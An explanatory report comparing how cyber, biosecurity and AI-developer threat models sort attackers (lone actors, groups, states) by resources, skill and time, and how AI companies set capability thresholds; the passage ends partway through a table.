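# Lone Actors, Small Groups and States in AI Threat Models, and the Resources That Limit Each

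## What does it mean to say that a resource limits an attacker?

A threat model is an explicit description of who might attack, with what resources, by what route and with what harm. Computer security engineers use threat models to decide which intruders a system has to withstand. Researchers on biological weapons use them to judge which kinds of people to worry about, and companies that train large AI models now use them to decide how much protection a model needs before release. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). That decision rests on the assumption that novices now fail because they lack something a model might supply.

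NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, recommends that for each threat developers record the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several such profiles because, for example, a criminal organisation and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

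Most threat models sort attackers into actor classes according to their resources. A lone actor is one person, or at most a few, doing all the work without an organisation's support. A small group has some division of labour and pooled money, but lacks the facilities and legal protection of a state. The boundaries vary between papers. For example, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts up to five people as a "lone wolf". Training is separate from actor class. A lone actor can be a novice, with little or no training in the relevant field, or an expert, with advanced training and practical experience in it.

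Resources determine an attacker's capability, meaning what they could do if they tried. Intent is whether they want to attack, and opportunity is whether circumstances allow it, such as having access to a building. An insider may be no more skilled than a colleague at another institution but still pose a different risk, because the insider already has access. NIST likewise lists motivation, willingness and capacity separately, and adds the number of malicious actors to the quantities to estimate.

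### Six resources

The literature describes roughly six resources: money, written knowledge, materials, facilities, coordination and time. A restaurant kitchen needs all of them. It needs money for rent before the first customer arrives, recipes, flour, an oven, and enough coordination for four cooks to get eight plates to one table at the same moment. It also needs time, because paying more does not make a sourdough starter develop faster.

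The sixth, tacit knowledge, is practical skill that people gain by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions convey poorly. In an interview in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compared laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost by apprenticeship, and remarked that having the recipe does not mean being able to bake a soufflé. Endy also named another obstacle, an inherited cultural prohibition on turning biology into a weapon. Because the prohibition acts on intent, it would hold back even a person with perfect technique.

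Time is an unusual resource because people usually give up before they run out of it. Righetti used past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long would-be biological attackers persevere, with data on diets and gym memberships as a sanity check. As a rule of thumb, about half give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. The uncertainty is wide (2% to 30% for the one-year figure), but if the rule is even roughly right, the length of a job is a substantial limit by itself.

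### Chains and weakest links

A bottleneck is the resource whose shortage most limits an attacker, so having more of any other resource helps little. There are two common ways to express this mathematically.

A chain model divides an attack into stages and requires the attacker to pass every one. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, set out such a model for biological risk. The chain starts with an intention, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes may be malicious or merely misguided, and it ends with a release. If the stages are independent, so that passing one tells an observer nothing about the chance of passing the next, the chance of overall success is the product of the separate chances:

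P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

If an attack has four stages with chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 (invented for illustration), its overall chance is their product, 0.0045, or about one success in 220 attempts. Help that raises one of the middle stages from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by 1.8. Raising the last stage from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles it, so a gain of two percentage points there does more than a gain of forty at a middle stage. Making the first three stages certain would raise the overall chance only to 0.02, a bit over four times its starting value, while making the last stage certain would raise it fiftyfold.

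A weakest-link model replaces the multiplication with a ceiling set by the scarcest resource. A surplus of any other resource adds nothing, just as extra bakers don't help a bakery with only one oven. If the same four numbers are the shares of each required resource that an attacker has, the ceiling is 2%, and raising one of the 50% resources to 90% doesn't change it. Raising the 2% resource to 50% makes the ceiling twenty-five times higher, but raising it further doesn't help, because the other two resources at 50% now set the limit.

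Most cases fall between the two, since resources can partly replace one another. A firm that is short of skill can hire people who have it. A lone actor who does the same becomes part of a group and has to coordinate it, which is one reason the weakest-link picture probably fits individuals better than it fits states. The chain model also becomes more like the weakest-link one when its stages differ a lot in difficulty. Sandberg and Nelson found that in this case actors are limited mainly by the most difficult step.

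Experts disagree about whether a single step limits attackers in practice. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one late stage is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the stages before it, and that this completely prevents poorly resourced attackers from causing the worst outcomes. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed saw no single technical step that blocks every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that removing one slice raises the risk and removing several raises it much more.

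Part of this disagreement is about which harm is meant. Montague is considering novel agents with global consequences, whereas Righetti's interviews were about epidemics that known viruses might be enough to cause. A stage that is nearly impossible to complete for one harm may not be needed for the other, so a claim about "the" bottleneck means little unless the harm is stated.

One weakness of chain models is that they magnify small differences, including differences that may be noise. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, used a five-step chain, with accuracy scores from an OpenAI exercise as stand-ins for the chance of success at each step. In that exercise, 100 people wrote answers to planning tasks, half with the internet alone and half with a chatbot as well. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the overall chance of success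 was about 0.5% for the internet group and 1.7% for the chatbot group.

With five steps, the typical step only has to rise from about 0.35 to about 0.44 to produce an effect that large, and the difference between the groups in the exercise was not statistically significant. Walsh offered the calculation as a demonstration of method, and pointed out that writing a plan and carrying it out are different abilities.

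### How many people try

A small chance of success per attempt can add up over many attempts. At the 0.0045 chance in the invented example, 100 independent attempts give a 36% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts make one nearly certain. Doubling the number of people who try raises the expected number of successes as much as doubling the chance of passing the hardest stage. A threat model that considers only how capable each attacker is can therefore badly misjudge the risk from a large class of attackers.

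Sandberg and Nelson built their model to find out whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones matter more. They assumed that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near one, and that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. In the model, an attack that did happen probably came from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps fell, weak actors quickly became the more likely source.

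Adding steps to an attack can make a strong actor the more likely culprit, even if nobody's abilities change. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for each strong one, and that a weak actor has a 10% chance of passing each step while a strong actor has a 90% chance. With three steps, the weak actors together produce ten expected successes and the strong actor produces 0.73. With four steps, the figures are 1 and 0.66. With five, they are 0.1 and 0.59, so the strong actor is much more likely to be the culprit.

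Headcount has to be multiplied by the share of people with the intent as well as the share with the ability. Righetti's baseline estimates, which assume no new help from AI, make this possible for lone actors. The third and fifth rows of the table are products of other rows.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
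| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able people | 30,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attempts by able people, per year | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

People with doctorates make up about 7% of the people able to carry out an attack but about half of the expected attempts. The difference comes entirely from the fourth row, where Righetti estimates that they try at ten to thirty times the rate of the other groups. Righetti grades the evidence on headcounts as high and the evidence on ability and intent as low, so the ranking of the three groups depends mostly on the least certain numbers. The last row does not account for attempts that the police stop or that fail for practical reasons outside the laboratory.

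### When stages are not independent

Multiplying the pass rates of an attack's stages is valid only if the stages are independent, which is doubtful because money and patience help at nearly every stage. Suppose half the people in a population pass any given stage 90% of the time and the other half pass it 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50%, so a five-stage chain model that multiplies the averages gives a success rate of about 3%. The actual rate is close to 30%, because the people who pass the first stage are mostly the same people who pass the other four.

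The error makes the risk look almost ten times smaller than it is, and it hides that practically all the successes come from the more capable half. Splitting the population into groups before multiplying, as Righetti does by education, removes only part of the error, because people with the same degree still differ in skill and persistence.

Dependence between the chance of success and the size of the harm can also lower the risk. Walsh observes that a more harmful choice may be harder to carry out, and that it may provoke a stronger public health response, which limits the damage. An analyst who raises the harm in a model while holding every probability fixed has probably overstated the danger.

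### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet. A chatbot that answers a question correctly gives no uplift to someone who would have found the answer just as easily with a search engine. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition doesn't compare the system with the person's other tools, so an impressive model can count as providing uplift even if its users do no better with it than without it.

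Even with a fixed baseline, the size of an uplift depends on how it is expressed. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of succeeding at some task from 1% to 5%, and an expert's from 50% to 75%. The novice has the larger relative gain, since their chance is multiplied by 5 and the expert's by 1.5. The expert has the larger gain in percentage points, 25 against 4, and the greater absolute reach, which is the level a person attains with the help. Any of these comparisons could accurately appear in a headline.

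Whether AI help for novices or for experts adds more risk depends on the rest of the chain and on how many people are trying. If a hundred novices try for each expert and the task is the whole job, AI help adds four successes among the novices and a quarter of one for the expert. If the job also has four further stages that AI doesn't help with, and a novice passes each one time in ten and an expert nine times in ten, the hundred novices together gain 0.0004 successes and the expert 0.16. NIST notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model's capabilities may help with only some of them.

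Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole classes of attacker. They argue that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, and are still limited by their expertise and by physical execution. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and infrastructure. States already have so much capability that their relative uplift may be small, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they have specialist staff and advanced facilities. The argument rests on what each class of attacker starts with. The trials that Chan and colleagues review tested novices, students and scientists, so the claim about states is an inference.

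An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's computers. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It depends on the choice of baseline, which changes as each release adds to the tools attackers already have. NIST advises developers to measure a model against those tools, and cautions that existing tools may serve some attackers better than an AI model would.

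## How do cyber and biosecurity studies sort attackers?

Computer security specialists usually rank attackers by their staff, money, time and access to the target, while biosecurity researchers look mainly at a person's education and practical experience. An AI company that writes one policy for both cyber and biological harm can easily miss this difference, because "low-resourced" and "novice" seem similar but describe different people.

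### RAND's ladder of operations

RAND, a US research organisation, produced the most detailed cyber scheme in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent theft of the trained parameters of advanced AI models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels to study how companies might protect their research ideas.

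| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
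| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

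Each row describes the most capable operations in its level. An operation too capable for OC1 belongs to OC2 if it is, at most, roughly comparable to one proficient person working for several weeks with $10,000. OC2 covers a tenfold range of budgets, while OC3 covers a hundredfold range, from $10,000 to $1 million. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and cautions that the titles are only examples and the definitions override them.

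The OC scale ranks operations, so the same attacker can appear at several levels. A capable hacking group is at OC2 when it attacks any vulnerable target it finds, and at OC3 when it spends months on one company. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

Published figures suggest these top levels are about the right size. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and notes that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. A hundred OC4 operations at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber forces, enough for one or two three-year OC5 operations at a time and little else.

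People, time and money all increase from OC1 to OC5. If "several days" means one working week, "several weeks" four weeks, "several months" six months and "years" three years, the budgets come to about $50,000 per person-year at OC1, $125,000 at OC2, $200,000 at OC3, $100,000 at OC4 and $330,000 at OC5. The total budget grows a millionfold, but the budget per person-year varies by less than a factor of seven, so the levels mostly measure how much skilled labour an attacker can use.

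Security analysts often judge how hard an attack is by its price, such as the cost of buying a newly discovered software flaw. Its main omission is infrastructure. RAND warns that this measure works badly for states, which build a capability once and use it many times, so each later operation costs them far less than the first. An intelligence agency can therefore do much more with ten million dollars than a wealthy newcomer can.

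Insiders fit badly into RAND's levels, which otherwise sort attackers by their resources. RAND puts a disgruntled researcher at an AI company in OC3 with a ten-person crime syndicate, although the researcher has much less money and hacking skill. RAND's reason, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, is that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the defences only partly overlap.

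RAND's experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for the most capable actor at each level. OC3 scores may therefore describe the insider for one method and the syndicate for another, even if no real attacker is good at both.

Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for OC1 because they rely on defenders' mistakes, so an attacker's budget and headcount are of little use in assessing those methods. There is also less public evidence about the upper levels. RAND's experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower three, and many national security specialists told RAND that the great majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

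### Skill and resources on separate scales

Companies and governments exchange information about cyberattacks in a standard format, OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), which includes a seven-level scale of attackers' sophistication. The levels differ mainly in what the attacker can do with tools:

- **None:** runs tools without understanding them.
- **Minimal:** uses well-known scripts and relies on other people for tools and strategy.
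- **Intermediate:** uses existing toolkits proficiently and plans the attack.
- **Advanced:** builds tools for weaknesses that other people have found.
- **Expert:** also attacks weaknesses that nobody has made public.
- **Innovator:** typically works in an organised, well-funded team that discovers new weaknesses.
- **Strategic:** a state actor able to influence products during their design or manufacture.

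OASIS Open, the non-profit body that maintains the standard, keeps this scale separate from an attacker's resource level because, it says, a brilliant attacker may have very few resources and a barely competent one may have those of a crime ring. RAND's single ladder can't show either mismatch. But the two measures overlap at the top of the STIX scale, where the definitions include funding, teams and state backing. A gifted person working alone could reach "expert" but would hardly count as "strategic".

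The standard also lists actor types and roles. The types include disgruntled insiders, insiders who cause harm by accident, and private companies that develop and sell attack tools. One attacker can have several types. The roles distinguish the person who directs an attack from the people who fund it, write the software or run the computers, so the standard can describe an attack in which no participant has all the necessary skills. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that these fields mainly serve as labels for sharing intelligence. They give little guidance on how difficult a test of an AI model should be.

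The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses broader classes. The main table in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, has three columns, and the NCSC defines each by intent, skill and resources:

| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
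|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Skill | High in both AI and cyber operations | Skilled in cyber operations | Novice |
| Resources | Ample | Some constraints | Limited |

The NCSC puts criminal gangs and mid-ranking states in the same middle column, so legal status doesn't determine an attacker's class. Its classes do take account of intent, which RAND's definitions leave out. A RAND-style scale can therefore rank an operation that nobody wants to carry out. The NCSC's classes describe attackers who are already active, and it used them to forecast how much AI would help each class over the following two years.

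The NCSC's table has no obvious column for a highly skilled person with little money. It also has no separate column for lone actors, so an opportunistic criminal who works alone is grouped with one who works with friends. The top column lists skill in AI as a separate requirement because the NCSC expected advanced uses of AI to depend on good training data, which the most capable states were best placed to have.

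### Training and experience in biology

Biosecurity typologies usually start with the attacker's education. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, sorted attackers into three classes in a 2014 work that Zhang summarises. Novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and expertise in a relevant discipline, but no practical experience of developing weapons. Experts also have that practical experience.

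The sub-expert class includes even a virologist with a doctorate and twenty years of laboratory experience, if none of that experience was in weapons work. The safety policies of some AI companies would call the same person an expert. A claim that AI "helps experts" can therefore refer to a large profession or to a small number of weapons specialists, many of them presumably veterans of state programmes.

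Other biosecurity researchers also rank attackers by knowledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts with "scientifically naive" users, who have at most very basic scientific knowledge or hands-on laboratory experience. It found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, and that AI's effect depends on the scenario. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a test of how much hazardous knowledge an AI model has, uses a similar order, from general knowledge of a field to expert knowledge of a discipline to knowledge specific to weapons.

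The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sorts attackers mainly by number of people. According to Zhang, its 2024 assessment by Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson separates individuals from groups and grades each on four abilities: AI research, training large models, customising existing models, and biological research. Two individuals would score very differently if, for example, one were an excellent biologist who had only used a chatbot and the other an engineer who could retrain a model but had never worked in a laboratory.

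The full title of *Who Should We Fear More* lists biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments, which differ in education, access and size. The paper's model ranks them all by power alone, so it is closer to RAND's ladder than to Ouagrham-Gormley's classes. A single quantity simplifies the mathematics, but placing a real person on the scale requires deciding how much power a doctorate gives compared with a million dollars.

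The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) sorts sources of catastrophic biological risk by institution and motive. Its categories are well-intentioned scientists whose routine work can go wrong, states, and non-state actors such as lone wolves, terrorists and apocalyptic groups. CNAS considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. On this account, the main limit on states, the best-equipped class, is that such an attack is of little use to them, which a ranking by resources would not show.

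Sorting attackers by personal education also makes it easy to overlook states and groups. Righetti estimates the risk from lone wolves and leaves misuse by states to separate analysis. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on both *Who Should We Fear More* and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's assessment. They think AI companies concentrate too heavily on a single terrorist with a virus, which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's estimates for lone wolves could be right even if this complaint is justified.

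### Why the measures differ

One expert can write a program that thousands of people without the same skill can run, and the two lowest levels of the STIX scale consist of people who use others' programs this way. Attack tools can also be cheap. RAND mentions a commercially available device, priced at $180, that gives its user full remote control of another machine. The NCSC describes criminals who offer their capabilities as a service, and predicted that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. In such a market, a person's capabilities depend a good deal on their budget, whatever their training.

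Laboratory skill is much harder to buy in this way because so much of it is tacit. Ouagrham-Gormley notes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users also have to adapt a written protocol to their own water, equipment, reagents and staff, so the same instructions can work in one building and fail in another. Some skill is unconscious and can pass between colleagues without either noticing. Even in the Soviet weapons programme, a factory that had the protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon took five years to produce it. By contrast, a computer program moved to a new machine usually runs as before or fails with an error message that someone has already explained online.

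Ouagrham-Gormley thinks many policy experts misjudge biological weapons because they borrow their reasoning from nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce materials. George Mason University (2024), describing her argument, adds that even a thorough understanding of civilian uses of biological agents doesn't easily turn into weapons expertise. This is why her typology separates sub-experts from experts. Specialists in each field have ranked attackers by the resource they believe is scarce, which is materials for nuclear weapons, knowledge for biological weapons and skilled labour for cyberattacks.

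Cyberattacks also depend on human skill, so they differ from laboratory work only in degree. The thousand specialists in an OC5 operation have expertise that is years ahead of what is public and can't be downloaded. In early 2024 the NCSC expected that writing malware and finding software flaws would continue to rely on human expertise for a time. In biology, some analysts argue that AI tools can overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier by giving step-by-step instructions and helping with troubleshooting. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners can't tell good guidance from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry them out. If she is wrong, sorting attackers by training would be much less useful in biosecurity.

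Her article also shows a weakness in any scheme that grades individuals. She describes communal knowledge, which a team creates together and no member fully possesses. It tends to disappear when the team separates. Knowledge is also held in an organisation's habits and the way it divides up work. On this view, no one person can have everything a weapons project needs, however well trained. She adds that each stage of development calls for different skills, so an expert at one stage can be a novice at the next. RAND's headcount is crude, but it captures part of what a ranking by individual training misses.

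### What each tradition leaves out

The cyber schemes formally include access to the target or to a workplace. RAND's experts widely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and STIX has two separate types for them. Biosecurity researchers also worry about insiders, as the disgruntled postdoc in Sandberg and Nelson's title shows, but the biological training scales rank people by education and do not record access. Two postdocs with the same degree therefore fall into the same class even if only one has a key to a high-security laboratory.

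The cyber typologies account for hired help in different ways. RAND counts it implicitly, because someone who pays specialists has a larger operation. OASIS Open has a type for companies that sell attacks and a role for the sponsor who pays. The NCSC puts companies that sell to states in its middle column and less-skilled hackers-for-hire in its lowest. A biosecurity typology based on personal training misses hired help, because someone with no scientific education and a skilled employee still counts as a novice. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's split between individuals and groups partly accounts for it, because the employer and employee together are a group.

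Cyber and biosecurity studies also treat time differently. RAND defines its attacker levels partly by time, and gives an OC2 attacker several weeks. Someone who works alone on one target for a year fits OC2 by headcount but OC4 by duration, and RAND asks readers to choose the level that fits best. Righetti treated time as a matter of behaviour and estimated how many people would persevere. Ouagrham-Gormley's classes don't include time, although skill takes years to acquire and a patient novice could in principle move up a class.

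Because of these differences, the schemes can classify the same attacker differently. Suppose three competent hackers work together for three months with $30,000. They exceed the OC2 ceiling on people, time and money, so they belong at OC3 with world-renowned criminal groups. On the STIX scale they are "intermediate" or "advanced", depending on whether they write their own tools, and in the NCSC's table they could go in either the middle or the bottom column. A similar trio of biologists would count as a lone wolf under Righetti's limit of five people. A finding about "lone actors" in biology can therefore apply to attackers whom RAND would group with criminal syndicates.

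Ouagrham-Gormley's scheme would class a virology postdoc with $5,000 and no background in weapons as a sub-expert. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would record an individual with a high grade in biology and perhaps low grades in AI. By headcount and budget alone, the postdoc would rank at OC2 on RAND's ladder, one level below ten well-funded people who had never worked in a laboratory. Most biosecurity researchers would reverse that order. RAND designed the ladder for theft from AI companies, and its numbers don't apply to laboratory work.

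The table below compares the six schemes. Few of them include a bottleneck for every class, so some of the bottlenecks listed are inferred from the class definitions.

| Scheme | Classes | Ranking variable | Bottleneck for the lowest class | Bottleneck for the highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | OC1 to OC5 | People, time, budget, infrastructure and access | Skilled labour and infrastructure | Priority: even leading states run only a handful of such operations |
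| OASIS Open | Seven levels, "none" to "strategic" | Skill with tools, with state backing at the top | Understanding of tools that other people wrote | None implied |
| NCSC | Three columns, from novices to highly capable states | Intent, skill and resources | Skill and money | Good data for training AI |
| Ouagrham-Gormley | Novices, sub-experts, experts | Theoretical training and practical experience | Both theory and practice | Knowledge that only teams and organisations hold, and joining the stages together |
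| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Individuals and groups, each graded | Three abilities in AI and one in biology | Ability in biology and in AI | None implied |
| *Who Should We Fear More* | A continuous scale, illustrated by biohackers, postdocs and governments | Power, a single quantity | The most difficult step | The same step, with better odds of passing it |

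## Which attackers do AI developers have in mind?

AI developers usually classify the people a model might help by their level of education, as biosecurity researchers do, and some use RAND's levels to classify the people who might steal the model. These descriptions appear in frontier safety policies, which set out companies' capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. A biological threshold typically specifies an attacker, a kind of weapon and an amount of help, and changing any of these changes which models reach the threshold.

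*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six member companies. The thresholds vary slightly, but all concern whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Members fully agreed only on the importance of testing how much models help low-skilled attackers. The Forum also cautioned that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and materials, so crossing the threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or more safeguards.

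The table below summarises four companies' thresholds. The Anthropic row is based on the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The OpenAI row is based on the Forum's text, and the other two on Zhang's collection of the policies in force on 21 April 2026.

| Company and date of wording | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, making known types of chemical or biological weapon | A "well-resourced team" making a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need |
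| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, creating known threats | An expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or a model doing all the work without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No other class of attacker named |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Low and moderate skill actors", alone or in small cells | "High-skilled actors", some in groups with extensive resources |

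Companies that set two thresholds pair weaker attackers with known weapons and stronger attackers with novel ones. Microsoft uses three levels. A model reaches "Medium" if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, "High" if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with a general science education, and "Critical" if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The less the attacker knows, the more the model has to supply, so a threshold based on a weak attacker can require a very capable model.

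### What Anthropic's models have reached

Anthropic has changed the attacker described in its higher threshold several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). By April 2026, the threshold's example was an expert-backed team with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, saying it wanted to track the threat better.

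The version in force since July concerns models that can replace scarce human expertise. The model would have to let a well-resourced team complete a weapon project, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. A footnote describes such a team as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The weapon has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

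The 2025 wording counted substantial acceleration of work that a state's own experts could already do. The 2026 wording requires the model to replace an expert whom the team lacks. A model that made existing specialists twice as fast but could replace none of them would arguably have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

Anthropic's recent judgements have been close enough for the wording of the threshold to matter. In February 2026 it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. In June it treated the more capable Claude Mythos 5 as having passed the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to pass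 the higher threshold under the 2025 wording.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic concluded that the model may pass CB-1 and does not pass CB-2. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, found that the CB-2 conclusion rests mostly on testers' reports that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These reports depend heavily on who the testers are. In one exercise, Anthropic used five biologists with doctorate-level training to represent a capable team, and each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours. The team described in the policy would have millions of dollars and presumably months to work.

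Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what result would have led to a different conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

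Anthropic also worries about attackers much more capable than those in the CB-1 description. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which frontier models could accelerate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This partly answers the complaint that AI companies think only about lone terrorists. A blanket block doesn't require the company to decide who is asking, although it also turns away legitimate biologists.

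### The user and the thief

Most thresholds imply a second kind of attacker, who steals the model instead of using it through the company's website. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. At CB-2, it recommends security roughly equal to the level RAND designed to withstand most OC4 operations, which are the standard operations of leading states.

Google DeepMind's policy separates people who might steal a model from people who would benefit from using it. According to Zhang's quotations, the company reasons that the low- to medium-resourced people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. This is a good reason not to prepare for a novice with no money breaking into a data centre. The argument is weaker if a capable thief might pass the model on, because the thief and the person who benefits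 could then belong to different classes of attacker.

### Who names an attacker, and how precisely

Zhang's survey covers the twelve developers that had published such policies. Nine of them describe an attacker for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and the exceptions are Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. Seven describe an attacker for cyberattacks, since Anthropic and xAI also have no entry there. Two of those seven give little detail. G42 refers only to "a determined actor", and Meta compares a model's work with that of human expert teams without saying who would use the model. Zhang leaves an entry blank when a policy doesn't describe who would cause a harm, even if the policy discusses the harm itself.

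The developers that do describe cyber attackers have a wide range in mind. Amazon describes someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber operations. Google DeepMind mentions well-resourced state actors. OpenAI writes of "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers". Magic, a small developer, is the most exact. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Even this attacker is hard to place on RAND's scale, because the headcount fits OC1 or OC2 but the time and budget fit OC3.

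AI developers use similar terms for attackers but often mean different things by them. Anthropic would describe a person with a bachelor's degree in chemistry as having a "basic technical background", Microsoft would call them "medium-skilled", and OpenAI would probably call them a "novice". Amazon's category, "a non-subject matter expert", would also include a professor of physics. Microsoft does not define "low-skilled". In Anthropic's footnote, "well-resourced" means having millions of dollars, while Google DeepMind applies the term to states. Meta lists a "well-resourced group" separately from one with "extensive resources", but the passages Zhang collected give no figure for either.

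Several companies promise that their tests will be realistic. OpenAI, for example, says it tries to approximate the high end of what attackers would get out of a model. Zhang argues that nobody can check such a promise unless the company says which attacker it means. For instance, the realistic number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the attacker's money and patience, and on whether they could tell which attempt had worked. A model that solves a task on 2% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 5 attempts about 10% of the time, and at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time.

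Most detailed descriptions of attackers come from companies that keep their models closed. Developers of open-weight models have published the least, and Zhang found that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed what attackers they have in mind. They may have unpublished analyses. But they have to identify the likely attackers correctly before release, because they can't fix a mistake afterwards by changing filters or withdrawing access, as a company with a closed model can.

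### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's remedy is a standard form. A developer would describe each attacker by choosing a level, or a range of levels, on six attributes:

| Attribute | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Prompts a model; runs a copy; builds systems around it; alters its parameters; advances the field |
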